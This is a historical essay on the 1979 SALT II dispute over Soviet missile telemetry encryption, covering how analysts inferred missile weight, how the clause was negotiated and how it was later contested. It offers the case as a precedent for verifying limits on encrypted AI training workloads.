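# The SALT II Telemetry Encryption Dispute as a Precedent for Encrypted AI Workloads

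## Missile telemetry, encryption and what monitors needed to know

In the SALT II telemetry encryption dispute, the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed over how much of the radio data from a missile test a country could encrypt while a treaty limited its missiles. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty, which came out of the second round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It capped the numbers of long-range nuclear missiles and bombers and limited some of their technical characteristics, but gave neither side a right to inspect the other's missiles. The United States checked Soviet compliance from a distance, partly by intercepting telemetry, the measurements that Soviet missiles sent back by radio during test flights. In the 1970s the Soviet Union began to encrypt some of those measurements. The negotiators settled on a text that permitted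 encryption except where it "impedes verification", but they never agreed on what that phrase meant.

The SALT II dispute may be a useful precedent for verifying any international limit on the training of powerful AI systems. The companies that train these systems encrypt their data and models to prevent theft, so a verifier (the state or body entitled to check compliance) would be in roughly the same position as American monitors in 1979, facing encrypted data of which only a minority is relevant to the limit. How far the comparison holds depends on what the monitors were trying to measure and why losing a single measurement could spoil the rest.

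### What a test missile transmits, and who listened

Telemetry is the stream of measurements that a missile radios to the ground during a test flight, such as its acceleration, its fuel flow and the moment a stage separates. *Telemetry Analysis*, a once-secret article by Brandwein for American intelligence officers, describes a routine that any missile range, Soviet or American, has to follow. Sensors turn each pressure, temperature or flow rate into an electrical signal, and the missile transmits these on many channels. Ground stations along the flight path relay the signals to a control centre, where engineers study one line trace per channel. The engineers have a key showing which sensor each trace comes from, and conversion factors for turning deflections on paper into units of pressure or temperature.

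Designers need broadcast telemetry because they have no other link to the missile after launch, and little of the missile survives the flight in a state worth examining. Range staff also need live data because they may have to destroy a missile that strays off course, as Bernard (2004) noted in *The Foreign Missile and Space Telemetry Collection Story*, a declassified history for the US National Security Agency (NSA). The alternative to broadcasting was to record the data on board and recover the recording, a method later called encapsulation. In *Soviets Push Telemetry Bypass*, the journalist Clarence Robinson (1979) reported American officials as saying that the Soviet Union was developing a "tape bucket", a capsule of recorded data that the missile would eject after staging and that would descend by parachute. Encapsulation leaves an eavesdropper with nothing to intercept, but range staff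 get no live data unless the missile also transmits.

Anyone with a good antenna in the right place can receive a missile's telemetry broadcast. Getting an antenna into the right place was difficult because these signals travel in nearly straight lines, and a missile on its pad is below the horizon of any distant station. Soviet intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) flew from Tyuratam in Kazakhstan, now better known as Baikonur, to the Kamchatka peninsula on the Pacific, so the United States needed listening stations at both ends. According to The Space Review's *Stealing secrets from the ether*, three sites in Turkey were the only useful land stations from 1956 to 1958. The CIA opened a post in Iran in 1958 and a second one, much closer to Tyuratam, in 1964.

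The main ground station at the Pacific end was on Shemya, a remote Alaskan island. *Telemetry Intelligence (TELINT) During the Cold War* (Bernard, 2016) describes its equipment as typically four large horn antennas under a protective dome on the roof, with racks of receivers on the floor below. Operators used oscilloscopes to check that they had tuned the signal properly, then recorded it on magnetic tape for the NSA to process. Two American range ships also sailed the Pacific several times a year when the United States expected Soviet tests, and Navy aircraft flew from Shemya to collect signals from missiles as they came down.

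Brandwein wrote that analysts relying on ground stations only occasionally received a signal from before the first stage burned out. They received signals from a missile still on its pad only when freak atmospheric conditions carried them along the earth's surface. Satellites eventually improved this coverage. The first American satellites built to intercept these signals flew in low orbits from 1963 and spent little time over their targets. The later RHYOLITE satellites flew very high and, according to The Space Review, could collect test signals nearly all the time, including from missiles still on the ground.

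Ground stations depended on the goodwill of host governments. The United States had evacuated its site in Pakistan by 1970, operations in Turkey stopped for three years from 1975, and the Iranian revolution closed the CIA's two posts in 1979, months before the Vienna signing. The US government considered using U-2 aircraft as a stopgap, but one official told Robinson that the aircraft's antennas were far less sensitive than those on the ground and that crews would need plenty of warning of a test. The United States therefore lost stations that had covered the start of missile flights just as the dispute over encryption reached its height.

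### National technical means and the rule of 1972

National technical means are a state's own monitoring tools, such as satellites and listening posts, used without entering the other state's territory. No agreement of the period defined the term, and Bernard thought the negotiators had probably left it vague on purpose. Perry (1977), in *Breakout Warning*, a secret RAND study for the US arms control agency, took it to mean reconnaissance satellites and a few large ground radars, with "technical" excluding human spies. Perry also observed that a satellite can photograph a missile silo whether or not its owner cooperates, but that every other American method depended in the end on Soviet signals staying open to intercept. Soviet engineers could cut off that source without touching an American satellite or station.

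SALT II's rule against concealment came from the Interim Agreement of May 1972, part of the first SALT accords. In that agreement, each side promised to avoid "deliberate concealment measures" that would hinder the other from checking compliance by national technical means. The rule exempted then-current practices in construction, assembly, conversion and overhaul. Negotiators repeated it almost word for word in Article XV of SALT II, then attached a text on telemetry.

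The rule covers only deliberate concealment that impedes verification of the agreement's own provisions. Harris, in *Breakout Part I*, a companion draft to Perry's study, concluded that a state had virtually no legal duty to leave anything else in view. On this reading, the text could even be taken to approve of cover and deception outside the verified items. The reading is hawkish and was written to warn American planners, but the text supports it. The rule's limits also explain why telemetry had little standing in 1972. The Interim Agreement chiefly froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count. Fuel flow and acceleration became relevant to compliance only when the two governments began to limit missile weight.

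### The limits that needed telemetry

SALT II did this in several places. Its central measure was throw-weight, the weight a missile can deliver beyond its main rocket stages. *SALT II Text* (1979), the published treaty, defines it as the combined weight of the reentry vehicles (the casings that carry warheads down through the atmosphere), the mechanism that aims and releases them, and the decoys and other devices for getting past missile defences. Launch-weight is the weight of the fully loaded missile at launch. Neither side could flight-test or deploy an ICBM with a greater launch-weight or throw-weight than the heaviest ICBM in service when the treaty was signed.

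Each side could also flight-test and deploy only one new type of ICBM, and it had to be a light one. The negotiators therefore had to define how far a state could modernise an existing missile before it counted as new. Under their definition, an ICBM was new if it differed from those tested by 1 May 1979 in its number of stages, in the type of propellant (liquid or solid) of any stage, or by more than 5% in length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight. Exceptions to the 5% limits covered missiles that became lighter because they carried fewer warheads or decoys.

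The design of the one permitted new type could change early in testing, but was restricted later. After the twenty-fifth launch, or the last launch before deployment if that came sooner, its dimensions and weights could not change by more than 5% from the values established by then. Over the last twelve launches up to that point, no dimension or weight could differ by more than 10% between any two launches.

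Another rule covered ICBMs of existing types that carried a single warhead and a device for aiming it, and required the reentry vehicle to weigh at least 50% of the throw-weight. Without this rule, a state could deploy a missile with a small warhead and much spare capacity, then quickly convert it to carry two or three. The American complaint in the 1980s about the Soviet missile known in the West as the SS-25 concerned this rule.

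Monitors could measure a missile's length and diameter from satellite photographs, if a satellite passed at the right time. Photographs don't show weight, so monitors had to infer launch-weight and throw-weight from how the missile moved, and telemetry was the most direct record of that motion.

### What an acceleration curve can and cannot settle

Brandwein called acceleration along the missile's length the single most important measurement. Its meaning follows from elementary mechanics. Let an engine push with constant thrust T. The missile starts with mass m0 and burns propellant at a steady rate k, so that after t seconds its mass is m0 − kt. If air drag is small enough to ignore, the acceleration that an instrument on board registers is

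a(t) = T / (m0 − kt)

The curve climbs, because the same push acts on less and less mass. Now divide the top and the bottom by k:

a(t) = (T/k) / (m0/k − t)

The first line has three separate unknowns (thrust, starting mass and fuel flow), but the second contains only two ratios of them, T/k and m0/k. So multiplying all three quantities by the same number doesn't change the curve. Brandwein's version is a(K1 − t) = K2, where K1 is the starting weight divided by the flow rate and K2 is the thrust divided by the flow rate.

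The ratio m0/k is the time the missile would take to burn away entirely if everything aboard were fuel. At that point the formula gives an infinite acceleration, so analysts found the ratio by extending the curve. In Brandwein's example, a second stage ignites 105 seconds into the flight and shuts down at 250, and the extended curve reaches infinity at 308. The stage burns for 145 seconds and the curve reaches infinity 58 seconds after shutdown, so whatever remains at shutdown weighs 58/145, or 0.4, as much as the propellant burned. Since the remainder includes the empty stage, this sets an upper limit on the payload, but only as a proportion of the propellant burned.

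Finding T/k takes more work because the intercepted trace has no scale. Analysts could work out the scale by reconstructing the trajectory on a computer or, more rarely, by intercepting telemetry from a missile still on the pad, where the accelerometer reads exactly one g. The calibrated curve then gives both ratios, but not the missile's size. T/k is a good clue to which propellants the missile burns.

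An example with invented round numbers illustrates this. Missile A weighs 100 tonnes at ignition, burns 500 kilograms of propellant a second and has a thrust of 1.5 million newtons. Missile B has twice the weight, burn rate and thrust, at 200 tonnes, 1,000 kilograms a second and 3 million newtons.

| Time after ignition | Mass of A | Acceleration of A | Mass of B | Acceleration of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
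| 0 s | 100 t | 15 m/s² | 200 t | 15 m/s² |
| 50 s | 75 t | 20 m/s² | 150 t | 20 m/s² |
| 100 s | 50 t | 30 m/s² | 100 t | 30 m/s² |
| 150 s | 25 t | 60 m/s² | 50 t | 60 m/s² |

For both missiles, T/k is 3,000 metres per second and m0/k is 200 seconds, so even an exact reading of the acceleration trace can't distinguish A from B. A monitor would also need another measurement, such as the fuel flow, k. If another channel shows that k is 500 kilograms a second, the starting mass, m0, is 200 × 500, or 100,000 kilograms, and the missile is A.

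American analysts had struggled to determine a missile's size even from unencrypted telemetry. In 1961 the Soviet Union began testing a missile that the analysts labelled the SS-8. Brandwein recalled in *The SS-8 Controversy* that by early 1963 the official estimate still allowed for a missile of either about 160,000 pounds or about 660,000. He compared the task to judging a car from its dashboard dials alone. An engineer could recognise a petrol engine but would struggle to say whether it was Volkswagen-size or Cadillac-size. One camp argued that the second-stage engine lost pressure within 0.16 to 0.18 seconds at shutdown, which in known engines indicated a small thrust. The other replied that a different valve would shut down a big engine just as fast. Two expert panels favoured a small missile in 1963, and the argument ended when the Soviet Union paraded the missile in November 1964.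 Methods had surely improved by 1979, so the episode is better evidence that telemetry could be ambiguous than of how well analysts could later resolve the ambiguity.

The treaty's tolerances left little room for ambiguity. Starting mass is m0/k multiplied by the fuel flow k, so a 10% error in fuel flow becomes a 10% error in launch-weight, twice the 5% margin that separated a permitted modification from a new type. The percentage error in throw-weight can be larger, because throw-weight is calculated by subtracting the mass of the empty stage from the mass at burnout. Suppose that missile A's 25 tonnes at burnout consist of a 17-tonne empty stage and 8 tonnes of throw-weight. A 4% error in the burnout mass is one tonne, or 12.5% of the throw-weight.

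Analysts who already know missile A's engine well can still detect a change in throw-weight from acceleration alone. If the 8-tonne throw-weight rose by 5%, the final acceleration would fall by 1.6%, from 60 to about 59.1 metres per second squared, which a well-calibrated trace might show. But the analysts would have to be sure that the engine had not changed, and they would check that using the channels for fuel flow and chamber pressure. The 50% rule was also easier to monitor than a limit in tonnes, because it concerned a proportion. If a small motor with steady thrust accelerates the payload at 2 metres per second squared with the warhead attached and at 5 without it, the warhead made up 60% of the mass the motor was pushing, whatever the total mass was.

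### One channel in fifty

An ICBM test used about fifty telemetry channels, according to the official who spoke to Robinson. He said that if encryption removed the fuel-flow data, the missile's range, throw-weight and launch-weight would be hard to determine. He was an unnamed source speaking to the press during the ratification fight, but the algebra supports his claim. The task would be hard but not impossible, because there were other ways to estimate a missile's size. Fuel sloshes in its tank at a rate that depends on the tank's diameter and the acceleration, so Brandwein and his colleagues could sometimes work out the diameter from a ripple in the fuel-level trace. The flow rate can then be calculated from the tank's size and the time it takes to empty. Each of these methods also needs either a readable channel or a good photograph.

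Encrypting a channel hid one measurement and also removed a check on several others. The Americans had neither the channel assignments nor the conversion factors, both of which later treaties would call interpretive data, so they identified traces by comparing them. A trace that followed the expected curve was probably acceleration. If small wobbles in it matched wobbles in another trace, the other was probably thrust chamber pressure, since pressure governs thrust. At shutdown, pressures in the fuel system collapsed in under a second, while the heavy turbine took four to eight seconds to coast to a stop, so analysts could identify a few more traces by how quickly they fell. Brandwein stressed that one identification led to the next, and that mistakes spread in the same way.

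Encryption also hid what kind of data was being withheld. Soviet negotiators argued that they should be free to encrypt data unrelated to the treaty, such as data on missile accuracy. SALT II did not limit accuracy, so the text of the treaty gave their argument some support. But once encrypted, accuracy data and fuel-flow data both look like noise to an eavesdropper. Robinson's official asked how the United States could be certain that none of the encrypted data related to verification, and he could not have established that from the intercepted signal alone.

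### Encryption and AI training

Encryption uses a key, a secret string of digits, to turn readable data into something that looks random. Anyone with the key can reverse the process. The same official said that Soviet engineers used a "one-time code" that was nearly impossible to break. If he meant a one-time pad, the key is random, as long as the message, and never reused. Every possible message of that length then fits the intercepted signal equally well, so no amount of computing can identify the real one. Everyday encryption uses shorter, reusable keys, and is secure in practice because there are too many possible keys for any computer to try.

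An AI model that answers questions or writes software is a very long calculation with billions of adjustable numbers, called model weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. Developers set the weights in a training run, which may last for months. Thousands of specialised chips feed the model pieces of text, compare its prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjust every weight slightly to improve the next prediction. The run produces a training log, which contains the code and settings, the order of the data, the decline in error over time, saved intermediate models, and records of which hardware was used.

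Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, each of which is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb for language models estimates the total as six times the number of weights times the number of word fragments in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights, trained on 10 trillion fragments, takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. States could cap this total much as SALT II capped throw-weight. Arms controllers might call either one a limited quantity, meaning something an agreement restricts. At two bytes each, the model's 100 billion weights fill 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive, so a developer has a commercial reason to encrypt them that is unrelated to any treaty.

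Computer engineers distinguish between encrypting data in storage, in transit and in use. Data in storage, such as finished model weights and old training logs, sit on a disk, and if they are encrypted, a thief who takes the disk without the key cannot use them. Data in transit are moving from one place to another, such as between two data centres or from a missile to a ground station. Soviet telemetry encryption was of this kind. Data in use are being processed by a chip, and they are harder to encrypt because an ordinary processor has to work on unencrypted data. Some newer chips keep a workload (any computing job, such as training or running a model) encrypted in memory and decrypt it only inside a protected area of the hardware that even the machine's operator cannot read.

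## How the SALT II encryption clause was negotiated, 1978-1979

In the summer of 1977, the Carter administration's Special Coordination Committee, the White House group that prepared arms control positions, initially decided to press for a ban on every form of telemetry denial, including encryption and encapsulation. Stansfield Turner, the director of the CIA, reserved judgment on whether to propose this to the Soviets yet, according to the State Department's *Summary of Conclusions of a Special Coordination Committee Meeting*. By the end of 1978, Turner was the ban's chief advocate, but the administration was about to accept a clause that permitted encryption unless it impeded verification.

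### The encrypted test of July 1978

Accounts differ on what happened before 1978. Officials told Robinson that the United States had objected to Soviet encryption in the Standing Consultative Commission, the private US-Soviet body that handled compliance questions, and that the Soviet Union had then stopped for a time. A State Department paper of July 1979, published in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979), lists the questions the United States raised in the Commission, and encryption is not among them. The department listed encoded telemetry among allegations in the press, and wrote that the government had not considered the practice to impede verification of the 1972 agreement. The official list is better evidence than Robinson's unnamed sources, though the administration had a treaty to defend when it published the list. The sources may have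 been thinking of a broader US objection, made after the Soviet Union increased its concealment of strategic weapons programmes in 1974. By early 1975 American analysts no longer saw the pattern of concealment growing.

Encryption had hardly hindered American monitors under the 1972 agreement, but SALT II would limit the missiles themselves. On 12 July 1978, in Geneva, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that limits on new and modernised missile types were among the most important issues still open. The State Department's *Editorial Note* on the meeting includes Vance's opening statement. On 29 July the Soviet Union test-fired an SS-18, its largest ICBM, and encrypted much of the telemetry. The timing may be a coincidence, since Soviet engineers would normally have planned a test more than two weeks ahead.

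This test first made encryption a serious issue in the talks, according to *U.S. Warns Russians to Stop Encoding Missile Data* (Burt, 1979). *Despite Earlier American Complaints, Soviet Encoded Missile Test Signals* (Kaiser, 1979) gives more detail from officials. The missile was a version of the SS-18 with a single large warhead, which one source said Soviet engineers had been having trouble with. All the information from the reentry vehicle was in code. Until then, the officials said, the Soviet Union had left the data relevant to verification uncoded.

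If the Soviets had encrypted only the reentry vehicle's data, American analysts could still have read the acceleration and fuel flow of the main rocket stages, which reveal the most about a missile's weight. But the conservative journalist John Lofton reported that 29 of the 31 radio channels in a later SS-18 test were encrypted, and those would probably have included data from the rocket stages. Sources evidently counted channels differently, since Robinson's official spoke of about fifty in an ICBM test and Kaiser of more than a thousand.

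### Turner and the sceptics

In Moscow in October 1978, Vance proposed a written common understanding on which test data each side could encrypt, according to *CIA Warns of Need to Block Cheating* (Beecher, 1978). The Soviet side rejected it. Turner, the head of the CIA, then called for a total ban on encrypting test data and cautioned the White House that without one he would be obliged to tell the Senate how hard the treaty would be to verify. Ratification needed the votes of two-thirds of the senators present, so a public warning from Turner could have prevented it.

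Burt's sources said that other agencies doubted the value of a firm stand, and some aides accused Turner of exaggerating the importance of the data and so setting back the chances of a treaty. Burt reported no technical grounds for these doubts, and the CIA refused to discuss the matter. Turner had a strong case for unfamiliar missiles, but the July test that started the quarrel was of an SS-18, which American analysts already knew well, so his case there was weaker.

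### Three days in Geneva

Vance and Gromyko met again in Geneva from 21 to 23 December 1978. According to Time's *Carter’s China deal may cause more trouble than he expected*, success seemed so close that two key members of the American delegation flew home for the holidays and the White House alerted the television networks to a possible announcement by Carter. On the first day of the talks, the Soviet Union tested another SS-18 with encoded telemetry.

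The Soviets had maintained that telemetry was irrelevant to verification. If that were true, encrypting it could never impede verification, and a rule that banned encryption only when it impeded verification would ban nothing. Vance therefore needed Gromyko to accept such a rule and to admit that encrypting telemetry could violate it.

Vance first made progress on the rule itself. In *Telegram From Secretary of State Vance to the Department of State* (1978), on the morning session of 22 December, he wrote that he understood Gromyko to have said the day before that the sides could agree in principle to ban any denial of telemetry that impedes verification. Gromyko now stressed that the Soviet draft, which used the word "provided", placed an obligation on the Soviet Union, and that the Standing Consultative Commission could consider disputes about it. Vance did not quote the draft, but "provided"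 suggests that it allowed encryption subject to a condition, as the final text does. Gromyko still had not expressly acknowledged that denying telemetry could impede verification, nor had he directly withdrawn the claim that telemetry was irrelevant.

The next morning the two men met for three hours, mostly alone and without interpreters. Vance read Gromyko a paragraph from his instructions and said that the practice of 29 July would impede verification even under the Soviet wording. Vance reported in *Message From Secretary of State Vance to President Carter* (1978) that Gromyko "did not contradict" this. Gromyko also reaffirmed that he accepted the modified language and said he would recommend it to the Politburo, the Soviet leadership's main decision-making body.

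Gromyko had therefore conceded a conditional rule, subject to the Politburo's approval, and a place to discuss disputes. When Vance said that the July test would have broken the rule, Gromyko neither agreed nor objected. The only evidence that the two governments shared this one example of forbidden encryption was Vance's report of Gromyko's silence. State Department historians later found no other record of the meeting. Carter wrote on the message that the Soviets "seem not to want an agreement at this time", although encryption was one of the few subjects on which Vance had made any progress that morning.

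Gromyko may have stayed silent because he agreed, or because he wanted to keep his options open. Sidney Graybeal, the American commissioner on the Standing Consultative Commission until 1976, warned senators in September 1979 that "Silence does not mean agreement". He was talking about unilateral American statements in general, and had in mind one from 1972, when the United States declared that it would treat any missile significantly larger than the biggest existing light ICBM as a heavy one. The Soviet side refused to adopt this definition and later deployed the SS-19, which was larger than the American statement allowed but did not violate the agreement. Gromyko's silence was more encouraging than that open refusal, but it did not bind the Soviet Union any more than the 1972 statement had.

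### From the January warning to the signing

The administration soon tried to add a second example. In January 1979 it told Moscow that the new provision would ban encoding like that used in the 21 December test, and that it would regard such concealment under a treaty as a violation. Officials explained to Burt that the provision did not specify which data monitors needed, and that some officials feared the Soviet Union would keep withholding key information about new missiles. Moscow had not responded when Burt's article appeared on 1 February.

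In April the Soviet Union again encoded data from the SS-18, in one test or several (officials remembered the number differently). The news came out in May, when Lofton asked about it at a White House briefing, and a Senate aide who opposed the treaty told Kaiser that the Russians were taking advantage of a government too eager for an agreement. Administration officials replied that the test had come before the two sides settled the encryption issue. They also said that in April the Soviet side had accepted the American position that SALT II would prohibit encoding such data from a new or modified missile. One official said the United States didn't care whether the Soviet Union encoded test data from an old system like this SS-18 "for the next 10 years".

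That remark is hard to reconcile with what the same administration had told Moscow. Vance had cited an encoded SS-18 test as an example of what would impede verification, and the administration had cited another in its January warning. The statements are consistent only if the Americans meant that the same practice would be a violation when applied to a new or modified missile. A Soviet official who read Kaiser's article could reasonably have concluded that the two tests no longer counted as examples of impeding verification.

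Monitors also had to establish that an apparently old missile was unchanged, and the Senate aide doubted that they could if the Soviet Union had encoded some of the data that would reveal a change. Officials answered that satellites and listening devices could recognise a familiar missile even when part of its telemetry was in code. That is plausible for a missile's general type, which shows in its size, launch site and flight path, but less convincing for a change in throw-weight just over the 5% limit.

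The clause the two leaders signed on 18 June does not include the understanding that officials described to Kaiser, and it does not refer to new or modified missiles.

### The clause, phrase by phrase

Article XV(3) of SALT II repeats the 1972 rule against deliberate concealment, and the negotiators attached several agreed texts to it, all of which appear in *SALT II Text*. The First Agreed Statement defines deliberate concealment as measures a state deliberately takes to hinder or impede verification by national technical means. The First Common Understanding applies the rule to testing. The article's exemption for current practices does not mention testing, so the Soviet Union could not defend encryption simply as an established practice.

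The Second Common Understanding is a single sentence on telemetry. It leaves each side "free to use various methods of transmitting telemetric information during testing, including its encryption". An exception, which refers to Article XV(3), forbids "deliberate denial of telemetric information, such as through the use of telemetry encryption", but only "whenever such denial impedes verification of compliance with the provisions of the Treaty".

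The clause allows encryption by default, so a state that encrypts its telemetry doesn't have to justify itself. The other side has to show that the exception applies. If the negotiators had written a general ban with exceptions for harmless data, the encrypting state would have had to explain why its data were harmless.

The opening words also made it unclear whether the clause covered encapsulation. In April 1979 officials told Robinson that the draft did not specifically preclude the "tape bucket". They believed the Soviet Union had been working on the device since discovering how much the United States relied on intercepted telemetry. The United States could argue that the clause forbids "denial" in general, since the words "such as" make encryption only one example, and that a missile that records its data and broadcasts nothing denies all of it. A Soviet lawyer could answer that the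 clause regulates only how data is transmitted, and that nothing in SALT II obliged a state to transmit any. The American reading is probably better, although the signed text does not mention encapsulation, which the Special Coordination Committee had named in 1977. The 1991 START treaty explicitly banned encapsulation.

If "deliberate" means only that the state hid the data on purpose, the word adds almost nothing, since nobody encrypts by accident. The First Agreed Statement suggests a narrower meaning, that the state must have acted in order to impede verification. The difference matters for the SS-18 tests, because Soviet engineers who were having trouble with a warhead had a reason to hide the data that had nothing to do with SALT. They would have done nothing wrong under the narrow reading, however badly they hampered American monitors, but under the broad reading only the effect would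 count. The wording supports both readings, because the Second Common Understanding refers to denial that "impedes" but also refers back to the rule on deliberate concealment.

Article XVII of the treaty also lets the Standing Consultative Commission consider "unintended impeding of verification". Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner in 1979, told the Senate committee that this phrase was new in SALT II. A government accused of deliberate denial could admit that its encryption had caused difficulties, say this was unintended, and offer to talk.

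The word "impedes" sets no threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that encrypting one channel raises the error in a launch-weight estimate from 3% to 8%. The monitor can no longer tell whether a missile has changed by more than 5%, so the encryption has clearly impeded verification. If the error rises only from 1% to 2%, the monitor can still catch most violations but has less margin. That is still an impediment in ordinary English, but the negotiators did not say whether it was one under the treaty.

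Whether encryption impedes verification also depends on what else the monitor can measure, and the United States lost some of its monitoring capacity during the negotiation. Early in 1979 the CIA lost its two listening posts in Iran, which had provided what Daniel Graham, a former director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, called a 24-hour watch on Soviet missile tests. The posts had also given enough warning to send aircraft from Alaska to observe the end of a flight. In a speech that Robinson reported, Graham, a critic of the administration's claims about verification, argued that stations in Turkey would be virtually useless because the Caucasus mountains were in the way. Planned U-2 flights from Pakistan were also in doubt, because the United States had just cut off aid to Pakistan over its efforts to enrich uranium.

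Encryption that left no gap while the Iranian posts were working could leave one after they were lost, because analysts might previously have recovered the encrypted measurement another way, for example from unencrypted signals early in the flight. The Iranian revolution could therefore turn an unchanged Soviet practice into a violation. Soviet officials could not have known when that happened, because they did not know exactly what the Americans could still collect.

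The last phrase, "the provisions of the Treaty", restricts the rule to data that bear on a treaty limit. General Edward Rowny, who represented the Joint Chiefs of Staff at the talks, objected to this restriction. In an interview for the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*, he called the December 1978 deal a "Catch 22". The Soviets promised not to encrypt information covered by the agreement's provisions, he said, and then refused to put what the Americans wanted into those provisions. Rowny considered the result meaningless, and it was one of the concessions that convinced him he could not support the treaty.

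Rowny was right that the Soviet side could go on encrypting data about a characteristic such as accuracy if it kept that characteristic out of the treaty. But his verdict is too harsh for the treaty as signed, because American negotiators kept proposing technical limits after December. In April 1979 Brezhnev complained to Carter about the new proposals, including a 10% limit on how much a new missile could vary over its last ten test flights (*Letter From Soviet General Secretary Brezhnev to President Carter*, 1979). The signed treaty contains a similar limit covering twelve launches, and each limit of this kind brought more telemetry under the clause. Rowny also recalled the American position as "No encryption, period". Some officials did want that, but Vance's telegram shows that the United States was already offering a conditional rule by 22 December.

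Nobody had the authority to settle any of these questions. On the Standing Consultative Commission, an American and a Soviet commissioner met privately in Geneva with their staffs. Its regulations did not provide for an outside arbitrator or a vote. The commission could "consider" questions of compliance, but if the two sides disagreed, each government remained the judge of its own conduct. The treaty also did not specify what would count as proof. To support a complaint, the Americans would have to connect the encrypted data to a treaty limit without being able to read the data. The Soviet Union could clear itself by disclosing the data, but it would then lose the secrecy it wanted from encryption.

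### Why both governments accepted it

The vague clause suited the Soviet side because it preserved the right to encrypt. The Soviets had turned down a written understanding on what each side could encrypt. The clause gave American missile engineers the same right, but the documents don't suggest that this mattered much in Washington. The administration had considered a total ban, which would have applied to American tests too.

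The United States had an interest in keeping the clause vague to protect intelligence. Soviet engineers would have learned from a list of channels that must stay open which signals the United States could intercept and identify, which it needed most, and what they could safely encrypt. Graybeal made this case to the Senate committee in September 1979. He was speaking only for himself, but had worked at the CIA until that January. He thought the negotiators had been "smart" not to specify which telemetry data or channels each side must leave open. He considered Soviet uncertainty about American monitoring one of the best deterrents to cheating. A general rule would also make it easier to challenge unexpected conduct, because the other side would be more likely to design around a precise one.

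Graybeal's best evidence came from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which prohibited testing air defence radars "in an ABM mode", meaning against long-range missiles, but did not define the phrase. In 1973 and 1974 American intelligence saw signs that the Soviet Union was using the radar of an air defence system, the SA-5, to track ballistic missiles in flight. The United States raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission. The Soviet side denied any violation, but the activity stopped soon afterwards, and Graybeal said that the United States had not had to reveal its sources. The United States had also stated unilaterally in 1972 that the restriction would not apply to radars used for range safety or for taking measurements at a test site. The Soviet side relied on that exception when challenged, and Graybeal conceded that this more precise statement "may have hurt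 us".

This was harder to apply to telemetry, as Graybeal partly saw. The United States could complain about a radar by describing what the radar did, but to complain that encrypting a particular channel impeded verification, it would have to explain what it had lost, and so disclose much of what a list would have disclosed. Graybeal called such discussions "one of the most sensitive and dangerous areas" of SALT II compliance, and warned against a "slippery slope" on which American officials revealed which channels they needed. The vague wording had only postponed the choice between protecting sources and making a convincing case.

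Graybeal also told the senators that the "spirit of the agreement" was an American invention and that only the letter mattered to the Soviet side. If so, a vague text gave the Soviet Union a great deal of room and restrained it only as far as it feared an American reaction. That reaction would depend on complaints that the Americans had good reasons to keep vague.

The October proposal suggests that secrecy was not the Americans' only reason for accepting vague wording. If Beecher's sources described it correctly, the administration was willing to list at least some categories of data that neither side could encrypt. It settled for general wording after the Soviets refused. Protecting intelligence sources was a real concern, but it was also partly a justification, made afterwards, for accepting the only text available.

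### The argument in the Senate

"Verification is going to be the cutting issue," Senator Joseph Biden said of the coming vote, as reported in Time's *Spies in the Sky* (1979). In its July paper, the State Department gave the administration's public answer on encryption in one sentence, explaining that SALT II specifically barred either side from deliberately denying telemetric information whenever this impeded verification. This was accurate, but the department left out the first half of the Second Common Understanding, which says each side is free to encrypt.

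The administration's other defence was the record of the Standing Consultative Commission. Buchheim wrote to the committee that in every case the United States had raised, either the Soviet practice had stopped or new information had settled American concerns. That record was a good reason to expect the Soviet side to take complaints seriously, but it was weaker evidence about telemetry because the State Department's list of those cases did not include encryption.

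Senator John Glenn, whose views on verification colleagues watched closely, objected in the closed hearing that administration officials were treating Soviet silence as acceptance of American statements. Buchheim, an administration official, agreed that such statements did not bind the Soviet Union and added that "we should never deceive ourselves" about this. They were discussing missile size, but the objection applied equally to the example that Gromyko had not contradicted. Glenn also doubted that any president who had spent millions of dollars promoting the treaty would be quick to accuse the Soviet Union of breaking it. Graybeal disagreed, arguing that an unresolved complaint would fester and undermine the agreement.

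According to *SALT Verification Fears Begin to Ease in Senate*, a press report from the summer of 1979, Glenn considered attaching reservations to the Senate's approval. One would have had the United States seek a voluntary agreement with the Soviet Union not to encrypt missile telemetry at all. The Special Coordination Committee had wanted something close to this in 1977. The Senate never voted on the reservation or the treaty. Soviet troops entered Afghanistan in December 1979, and in January Carter asked the Senate to postpone considering the treaty.

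## The American complaints and the Soviet replies, 1981-1987

Both governments promised to observe SALT II even though the United States had not ratified it. Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)* reports that Carter announced in 1980 that the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and that Brezhnev made a similar statement. In May 1982 President Reagan said he would do nothing to undercut the treaty if the Soviet Union showed equal restraint, and Soviet leaders again agreed. The telemetry clause had its first serious test under this arrangement, because Soviet engineers were by then encrypting far more telemetry than in 1979.

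### The growth of encryption

The Soviet Union had encoded some of the 40 to 60 telemetry channels on its test missiles since the mid-1970s, and reportedly began encoding much more around 1981, according to the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986). American complaints came to centre on three missiles. The SS-24 was an ICBM with several warheads, which the Soviet Union began testing in 1982 and declared to be the one new type that SALT II allowed. The SS-25, a single-warhead ICBM carried on a truck, began test flights in early 1983. The SS-N-20 was a submarine-launched missile, so the rule on new types, which covered only land-based missiles, did not apply to it, but SALT II also capped the throw-weight of submarine missiles.

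Critics of the treaty quantified the increase. James Hackett, in the Heritage Foundation's *Violating SALT* (1984), wrote that the Soviets had encrypted more than 90% of the SS-25's test data. A list that a senator placed in the Congressional Record alleged "almost total encryption (95 to 100%)" in ICBM tests. On a missile with 40 to 60 channels, encrypting 90% would leave four to six readable, and encrypting 95% would leave two or three. Both writers wanted to show that the Soviet Union was cheating, but the administration's own wording suggests that their figures were close. In *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (March 1987), Reagan told Congress that "extensive encryption" had impeded verification. The secret directive behind that report, the State Department's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, has the same sentence but says "almost total encryption".

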